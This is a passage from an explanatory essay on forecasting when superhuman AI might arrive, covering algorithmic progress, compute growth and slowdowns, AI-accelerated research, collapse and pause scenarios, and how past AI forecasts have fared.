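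The table applies this to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the difference in computing between GPT-3's training run and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. In its scenarios, computing grows either 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips has recently, or 1.5-fold, as it would if budgets stopped rising.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years if computing grows 2.5-fold a year | Years if computing grows 1.5-fold a year |
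|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 68 |
| 1.3-fold | 23 | 41 |
| 2-fold | 17 | 25 |
| 3-fold | 14 | 18 |
| 10-fold | 9 | 10 |
| 50-fold | 6 | 6 |

A forecaster who assumes 1.3-fold software progress when the true rate is 3-fold puts the date ten years too late in the first case and 23 years too late in the second. Even if the forecaster knows the requirement and the growth of computing exactly, Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold leaves the date uncertain by 11 or 19 years.

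The same uncertainty affects estimates of how far AI has already come. The largest training run by December 2026 has probably used about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but Cotra's anchors are based on the algorithms of 2020. Six years of progress at 2-fold a year would make that run equivalent to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2020, well short of her short-horizon anchor. At 10-fold a year it would be 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, about a sixth of the medium-horizon anchor. At 50-fold it would be 8 × 10<sup>37</sup>, almost the long-horizon anchor. Two forecasters can therefore accept the same anchors and hardware figures yet disagree about whether AI has most of the way left to go.

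### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Cotra's report is a good test of how much this rate matters because she published each assumption separately. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In February 2026 the blog's author, Scott Alexander, reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that its median was about twenty years too late.

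He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of compute, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. The table divides the total error between physical compute and algorithms. The forecast for physical compute is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms.

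| Quantity | Forecast growth per year | Crox's figure | Share of the error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computing | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | About a quarter |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | About three quarters |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | All |

Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the model's date moved from 2043 to 2030.

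Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She started from the AlexNet result and lowered it, partly because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow test but can't yet test progress towards transformative AI. Alexander explained that AlexNet was a poor guide because matching it had become easy, with few improvements left to find. Algorithms for harder tasks were improving faster.

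The corrected figures are also uncertain. Crox's data include companies' plans for the next few years, so they are partly a forecast. His figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computing is below the fivefold growth that Epoch AI has measured for leading language models since 2020. With fivefold growth, algorithms would account for about three-fifths of the error. Threefold algorithmic progress is also one of several estimates. With Ho's estimate of tenfold, effective compute would have grown 36-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take less than eight years, ending around 2028.

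Alexander considered the method largely vindicated, since correcting one or two inputs would have given a forecast that looked prescient six years later. Critics found this too generous because much of the recent progress came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cotra's model did not account for such a change, which was the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had warned about. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

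The critics also objected to Alexander's remark that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out. They argued that a sensible average is no evidence that the method works if the reasoning behind the extreme anchors is unsound.

Reasoning models fit the arithmetic fairly well. By one estimate, the early ones brought about a tenfold gain in training efficiency, or one order of magnitude out of twelve, so they moved the date by about a year at the corrected rate. The critics have a stronger case about prediction, because nobody could have known in 2020 which estimate of algorithmic progress would prove right, and the model treated it as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had complained that fixed values for this rate and for computing prices made Cotra's range of dates too narrow. Using a distribution for each would have put more probability on early dates.

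### Whether software gains depend on hardware

A slowdown in hardware would disrupt a forecast less if software kept improving independently, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen nearly a millionfold between them, yet Ho noted that their designs are not very different.

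Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested one explanation, that some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. They trained small language models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9, though multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

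Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at several sizes: the older LSTM, which reads text one piece after another, and the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from the Transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and training data. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes made up 88% of the progress since 2012 that they could account for.

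A steady rate of measured progress can come from using more computing power on one old invention. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with one later refinement. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at twofold.

The conclusions extrapolate far beyond the evidence, from experiments that used less than about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to runs at least ten thousand times larger. Ho also observed that capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if scale alone drives progress.

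Better data may explain part of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold, but measured together they improved it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Such gains could continue during a hardware slowdown, but Patel and Han thought that careful data selection might matter less for large models. Most of the collections also came from the same stock of web pages, which developers can't keep improving indefinitely by filtering.

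Computing also limits research, because developers need it to try out ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithms improve only as fast as the computing available for experiments allows. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of AI's abilities. They measured ability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Using OpenAI's projections, in which computing growth slows after about 2028, they estimated that AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

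The date depends heavily on whether the two rates are linked. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, closing the twelve-order gap takes 14 years. If the growth rate of computing halves and algorithms are unaffected, it takes 18 years. If algorithms slow in proportion, it takes 27. A forecaster who treats hardware and software as independent will therefore give an interval that is too narrow, especially at the late end. The true wait after such a slowdown is probably between 18 and 27 years, since Whitfill and colleagues assumed that computing is the only input to research and tested part of their model on just two families of AI models.

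### AI that speeds up its own research

Their model also rules out AI taking over the work of improving algorithms and doing it much faster. There are early signs of AI helping with this work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code that would have taken very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This measures programming output, and the discovery of better algorithms may not speed up as much.

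Models of a feedback loop usually start from a number *r*, the return to research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles the number of researchers, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

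Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho pointed out that they are based on algorithmic progress of threefold a year, so using his own figure of tenfold would raise them. But some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower the estimates. Overall, he came to think runaway progress was less likely than he had believed, though still possible.

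Other limits are in dispute. Phil Trammell argued in a 2026 report for Epoch AI that companies may struggle to divide work among millions of AI researchers and combine the results. This difficulty is part of the production function that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

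It may also be hard to tell when an acceleration has begun. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

The effect on the date depends on how much more progress superhuman AI requires. The next table assumes that computing grows 2.5-fold a year and that algorithms improve 3-fold a year until AI speeds up algorithmic progress two years from now. With a tenfold speed-up, algorithms improve by almost five orders of magnitude a year. Ho put the chance of roughly five orders in a year at about 15% if AI automates AI research.

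| Speed-up after two years | Years to close a gap of 6 orders | Years to close a gap of 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Twofold | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| Tenfold | 2.8 | 4.0 |

For the larger gap, not knowing the size of the speed-up makes the date uncertain by nearly ten years. But if a tenfold speed-up were certain, raising the computing requirement by six orders of magnitude would add little more than a year. The date would then depend mainly on when the speed-up began, with each year's delay in the speed-up postponing arrival by about ten months.

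## If progress stalls or civilisation falls back

All the waits calculated so far assume that computing and software keep improving until the gap closes. Vinge (2005) warned against extrapolating trends and, in the *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* part of the same talk, considered what could make exponential growth collapse, level off or continue.

### Vinge's scenarios

Vinge called the collapse "The Machines Stop". He doubted that faulty software could cause it as long as the world ran many different programs, because they would not all fail together. Semiconductors worried him more because they are in almost everything, and many are so alike that a single cause could disable a large share of them at once. The obvious example was an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages circuits, but Vinge thought that any technology so uniform and widespread was a single point of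 failure. He expected people to ignore the danger because they could not measure it and the rewards of adding more chips kept growing. Chip factories also run on chips, so such a failure could damage the means of recovery too.

Progress could level off if engineers ran out of ideas for better hardware, or if programmers could not manage complexity above some limit. Vinge suggested a rule he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount to what software could do, so exponential progress in hardware would bring only linear progress in software.

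Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, developed this into a chain of causes he called the Age of Failed Dreams. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Buyers lose interest in advanced chips that nobody can properly use, so manufacturers slow their schedules. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Moore's law eventually fails, possibly before engineers reach any physical barrier. A forecaster who treats hardware and software as independent would miss this possibility, because the software failure causes the hardware plateau.

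The chain has not started in the way Vinge described. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and developers now train their most powerful programs instead of writing them line by line. In his 1998 replies to the commentators, Vinge said a shift from engineering to methods resembling biology would be a sign that superhuman AI was coming. He would have bet on stagnation if programmers had kept specifying every system in detail.

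His 2007 talk also described three scenarios that might follow the Age of Failed Dreams. In one, environmental stress drives nations back to a nuclear stand-off that ends in war. In another, a smaller population enjoys a long and peaceful golden age. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. According to *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, Vinge thought the Wheel of Time the most probable. He admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep or long such cycles would be, except that the worst might kill everyone.

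In both talks, Vinge still regarded superhuman AI as the most likely outcome other than catastrophe. The Long Now summary omits that condition and reports the stronger claim that he thought it the most likely outcome overall. Someone who gave catastrophe a 50% chance, superhuman AI 30% and a plateau 20% would agree with Vinge's own wording, but could not put an end date on an 80% interval for its arrival.

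David Brin, another science-fiction writer, had offered a similar list in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. Humanity might achieve a singularity, or at least a more knowledgeable society; it might destroy itself; or it might retreat into a more traditional society that discouraged the exploration leading to either result. Brin thought a singularity highly likely, but his main reason was that the alternative was "too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, so he thought people needed to become much wiser quickly. That is a reason to hope for the first outcome, but it isn't evidence that it will happen. Vinge replied that self-destruction seemed quite plausible to him, and that a traditional society would probably have its own fallen civilisations.

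Bostrom and Karnofsky later drew up similar lists of outcomes by considering much longer periods. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom distinguished extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition. He doubted that collapse and recovery could alternate forever, because something would have to stop civilisation both from falling too far to recover and from rising far enough to escape the cycle. Karnofsky argued in 2021 that the world economy cannot keep growing at a few per cent a year for another ten thousand years, since it would run out of atoms, so growth must level off, collapse or first become explosive. Both arguments concern thousands of years, and neither gives the chance of a plateau or a collapse in the next twenty years.

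### How much a slowdown would delay AI

The effect of slower growth is easier to calculate. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, AI's abilities grow half as fast when computing grows half as fast. They measure ability by "time horizon", a measure taken from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Under the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent needs.

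The model has two equations:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

yearly growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

Here *C* is the compute used for training, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute used for experiments. *F* is the unknown function that turns effective compute into ability. The exponent λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

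Algorithms can improve by a steady percentage only if *E*<sup>λ</sup> rises as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>. Their growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of experimental computing. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's computing, both *A* and *C* grow in proportion to the total.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and computing both grew at steady exponential rates. In this model, that requires *F* to be a power law, in which each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the exponent at 0.454, which makes that factor about 2.8. Under a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

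Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay almost the same while the amount of computing varies. After allowing for differences between the families and the tests, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons, or 95% after a correction for how developers balanced model size against training data. The gains shrank somewhat among the largest models. When the forecast allowed for this, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as well as computing made little difference, since halving the growth of computing still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

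The delays are longest for the hardest tasks. In OpenAI's projection, computing grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, so abilities that AI reaches before then arrive almost on time. Harder tasks require more progress after growth slows. For the same reason, the delay for month-long tasks is longer at 80% reliability than at 50%.

The steady trend behind the model did not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on METR's data, gives the old doubling time for the time horizon as seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. METR published new measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and that the best models can finish tasks of about a working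 week. But by the figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, new computing capacity has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023.

A change in how developers use their compute may explain the difference. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now takes most of it. Developers could therefore increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, but only until it became the largest part of that total. The forum essay so predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. This had not happened by November 2026, but if it does, the link between compute and ability may hold again.

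The new measurements suggest that the model's dates are too late. A working month is about four working weeks, so going from week-long to month-long tasks takes two more doublings, which would take seven months at the recent pace and fourteen at the old one. AI would then reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability between mid-2027 and early 2028, before the projected slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues projected 2029 without a slowdown and 2033 with one. Errors in METR's data are unlikely to change these dates much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the recent pace that would shift the dates by only about four months.

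However, METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can mark, and AI does worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Superhuman AI has to beat the best people in practically every field, so its arrival date may depend on its weakest skills. Those skills may still be well short of that level when progress in computing slows.

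Whitfill and colleagues accept that the model's rule would also fail once AI began to speed up the development of its own software. That may have begun. Newsroom America summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such an acceleration could well continue even if computing stopped growing. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated would then be too long.

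### Soon or much later

Some forecasters conclude that powerful AI will arrive either before spending growth runs out or much later. 80,000 Hours argues that AI improves quickly because companies are exponentially increasing their computing power and research staff, and that neither can keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030. It expects progress to slow unless AI is good enough by then to pay for further growth or make up for the shortage of researchers. It estimates that advances that now take two years would take three to five if only the growth in computing slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slowed as well.

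Building time could slow the growth of computing even without a shortage of money or materials. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho estimated that a company needs about six months to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to three years to build a very large data centre and four to five years to build a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Investors will probably want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI's growth at the time, 2.2-fold a year, implied a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Edelman and Ho thought it would slip to about 2035. Epoch AI has since measured OpenAI's spending on computing as growing threefold a year and Anthropic's as growing fourfold, so the slowdown had not reached either company by late 2026.

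The date formula can show how much a slowdown would widen the range of arrival dates. Suppose computing grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together closing the gap by 0.88 orders of magnitude a year. After four years, computing growth drops to 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, so the gap closes by only 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. The table compares this slowdown with uninterrupted growth for a forecaster who considers every gap size up to some maximum equally likely.

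| Largest possible gap | Growth after four years | Chance of arrival within four years | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders | Continues | 35% | 6 years | 1–10 years |
| 10 orders | Slows | 35% | 8 years | 1–18 years |
| 20 orders | Continues | 18% | 11 years | 2–21 years |
| 20 orders | Slows | 18% | 21 years | 2–41 years |

The slowdown roughly doubles the width of the interval, but it does not create a period when arrival is unlikely before it becomes likely again. With a largest gap of ten orders of magnitude, the chance of arrival falls from about 9% a year to 4% and stays there. A good deal of the probability falls in the years just after growth slows, so "soon or much later" is too stark a description.

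80,000 Hours gives probabilities that also fit this milder version: 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including a delay of decades. The author says these figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

Progress may not slow much if AI does more of the research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, tests this with an eight-parameter model. It assumes that computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that growth then declines from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Even so, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. In the model, people work only on tasks that AI can't yet do, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. This more than makes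 up for the slower growth of computing.

Kwa thought that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it. In his model, they arrive later only if new algorithms become much harder to find and gains in capability lead to automation unusually slowly. But he called the inputs educated guesses, and he could not test the model on earlier data because AI had automated so little research before 2025. Superhuman AI in the broad sense would also come later than automated AI research. Judging by the model, slower growth in computing is not enough to support the "much later" part of the argument, which also requires that AI fail to take over much of its own development.

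If progress stalls, the forecast becomes later and less precise. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI scenarios, said they might become less certain of the date if new data pointed to a later one. Computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed produces a wider range of dates.

### Financial retreat and war

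Investors could end the growth before any physical limit does. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that current trends can continue to 2030, and that the most credible reasons they might not are changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as investors losing confidence. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI becomes superhuman at tasks with checkable answers but stays poor at long, ill-defined ones. Once it has automated the checkable tasks, its revenue stops growing, cheap open models remove the profits, and companies cut investment. This is close to Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, except that the cause is disappointing sales rather than software that doesn't run.

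War could interrupt the supply of chips, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. 80,000 Hours thinks a conflict over Taiwan, an economic crisis or another disaster could delay larger training runs by several years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 how likely such events were to derail the development of human-level AI at roughly human cost by 2043. They gave war 30%, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as their main example, pandemics 10% and severe depressions 5%. The chance of avoiding all three is about 60% (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95), so the combined risk is about 40% over twenty years, or about 2.5% a year. These figures are judgements about the risk of missing the 2043 deadline, which even a short interruption could cause if AI were due shortly before then.

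A halt in chip production would delay AI by less than the length of the halt if software kept improving. Suppose the gap is six orders of magnitude, with computing growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, so the wait is 6.9 years. A war then stops the supply of new chips for three years, but existing computers keep working. If algorithms improve at the usual rate during the war, AI is delayed by about 1.4 years. If they stop improving because researchers have no additional computing for experiments, the delay is three years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expected better hardware and algorithms to only partly offset a slowdown in the use of computing. A halt that outlasted the chips' working life would be worse, because the amount of computing would start to shrink.

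### Collapse and recovery

In a collapse, people would also lose factories, skills and working computers. Sandberg argued in 1998 that such losses are rarely permanent. Builders forgot how to make pyramids and Roman concrete when the civilisations that used them fell, but Hellenistic Greek engineers could do everything the Egyptians had done centuries earlier, and more. People generally pass on useful knowledge. It vanishes when they no longer need it or can't get the materials, and even then it may survive in ruins and manuscripts. Sandberg thought a global disaster could destroy technologies that depend on a complex international economy, but only temporarily unless it profoundly changed how societies develop. Vinge agreed at the time that such destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress.

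The argument is good evidence that humanity would eventually make computers again, but it gives little help in dating superhuman AI to within twenty years. A dark age of two centuries is temporary on Sandberg's scale of several thousand years, but it would make a forecast of 2040 wrong by two hundred years. Advanced chips also fall under Sandberg's exception. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and a manual would not replace its suppliers and experienced staff.

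There is very little evidence on how long recovery would take. Vinge could cite little beyond a book by the geochemist Harrison Brown, Herman Kahn's study of nuclear war and his own novel, and he asked for better references. Most of that speculation concerned only the first recovery. A pandemic that left factories intact might delay progress by a few years, while a large nuclear war might delay it by decades or centuries. A forecaster who includes collapse therefore needs a range of recovery times as well as a yearly probability of collapse.

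### Laws and treaties

Brin's third option, a society that discourages dangerous exploration, resembles modern proposals to halt AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, slowing progress in both computing and algorithms. People could still use current AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks, and hardware trends can't be used to predict when that would be.

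In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have appeared in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the plan as an agreement in 2029, a pause from 2035 at the level of the top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

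Gan, an economist, modelled how long such a pause could hold. One country leads by six months, and because its rival benefits from copying it, the rival would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. That gives the leader time to detect cheating and respond. But both countries' computing doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project could advance ever faster. After two years, the rival could catch up in less than six months. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and after about nineteen months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. The planned five-year pause is much longer than either. Gan's payoffs and costs are illustrative assumptions, so the model shows a weakness in such agreements but does not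 predict when one would fail.

His equations also imply that a pause delays AI by less than its own length. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Research capacity doubles every year as computing accumulates. If a five-year pause began at the start of those 18 months, capacity would be 32 times greater when the pause ended, and the remaining work would take about one month. The pause would therefore delay the result by a little over three and a half years. A pause that broke down after nineteen months would delay it by only about nine months. For a pause to cause a longer delay, governments would have to limit the production of chips as well as their use.

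Published forecasts often exclude deliberate halts. The 80,000 Hours probabilities assume no major pause, and Kwa's 2036 limit makes an exception for one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that regulation would derail their target by 2043. Even a 15% chance of a long pause would lower the 80,000 Hours probability of arrival before 2036 from 70% to about 60%.

### What a small yearly risk does to an interval

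Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval for the arrival of superhuman AI runs from ten to thirty years from now, assuming nothing interrupts progress. Suppose also that each year carries a 1% chance of an interruption long enough to push arrival beyond the interval. The chance of avoiding such an interruption for twenty years, the middle of the interval, is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. The chance that AI arrives within the interval then falls from 80% to 80% × 82%, or about 65%.

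| Yearly chance of a long interruption | Chance over 20 years | Chance of arrival within the original interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 72% |
| 1% | 18% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 48% |

The last row uses the yearly rate implied by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for war, pandemic and depression. It would apply only if all such interruptions were long, but many would probably last just a few years.

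To restore the interval to 80%, the forecaster has to move its late end further out, and how far depends on how long interruptions last. If the original uncertainty follows a bell curve and the yearly risk is 1%, ten-year interruptions move the late end from 30 years away to about 34. Thirty-year interruptions move it to about 51, making the interval about 40 years wide. If interruptions are permanent, no date is late enough, because the chance that AI never arrives is well above 10%. The early end hardly moves in any of these cases.

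The same risk matters less when the expected date is near. If the probability that superhuman AI arrives two to twelve years from now is 80%, a 1% yearly chance of a long interruption lowers it to about 75%. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI in the early 2030s can therefore almost ignore this risk, while one who expects it in the 2060s must allow for a roughly 30% chance that an interruption comes first.

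## How dated forecasts have fared

Every interval calculated so far is only as accurate as the forecaster's inputs. Published forecasts allow an outside check, because people have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s and many of those dates have passed.

### The Armstrong and Sotala study

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected them for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

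Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, he used it unchanged, since the collection held about equal numbers of each. These rules discard a lot of information. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, becomes just 2017. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be converted to dates fifty years apart, though people probably mean much the same by them.

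Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, and seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that the experts were forecasting badly. They had expected this because research on expertise finds that people judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait a lifetime to find out. AI Impacts drew the narrower conclusion that many of the dates must be wrong but the collection as a whole could still be informative.

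Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They called the expert figure weak evidence for the saying. They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, that people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, whereas the law implies that older people should predict much shorter waits.

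### What later checks changed

Armstrong and Sotala's study became best known for its finding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, and did not record who had made it. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

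| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, but the table can't show which knows more. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, so they may have been optimistic before they became experts.

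A second argument in the study also fails. By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed, and the waits they had predicted for AI looked much like those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this comparison is biased. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 if it predicted AI in ten years, but not if it predicted AI in thirty, so short waits are overrepresented among the failures.

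AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away, although the six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic. Forecasters who keep predicting AI the same number of years away as decades pass don't seem to be learning much from events, but they may be rational and honestly expressing their ignorance. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median date about 23 years away, and is right to do so until evidence changes that estimate.

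Public predictions may also come mostly from people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts found that median dates in surveys are about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports the oldest known survey, which asked 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three-fifths were therefore too early, and the rest were right but had chosen a range with no end date.

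### Scoring the hardware forecasts

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 1972 to 1989, provided that somebody built one within a century. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the date for a machine that could design its own successors, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000. By 1970 his date for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, give or take ten years. The 1959 and 1970 forecasts gave ranges of 17 and 20 years, about the decade or two in question here, and both were wrong.

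Vinge was right that superhuman AI would not arrive before 2005. The latest date in his range, the end of 2030, has not yet passed. He was also right that thinking machines would require hardware that substantially exceeded estimates of the brain's computing power.

Moravec repeatedly changed his forecast dates and recorded the changes. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he proposed a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the plan needed a million connected microprocessors and a few billion dollars, an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody tried it, so the forecast was never tested. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, lists the dates that followed. He first expected human competence from multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years.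 In 1988 he expected it from $10,000 computers in forty years, and in 1998 from $1,000 computers in another forty.

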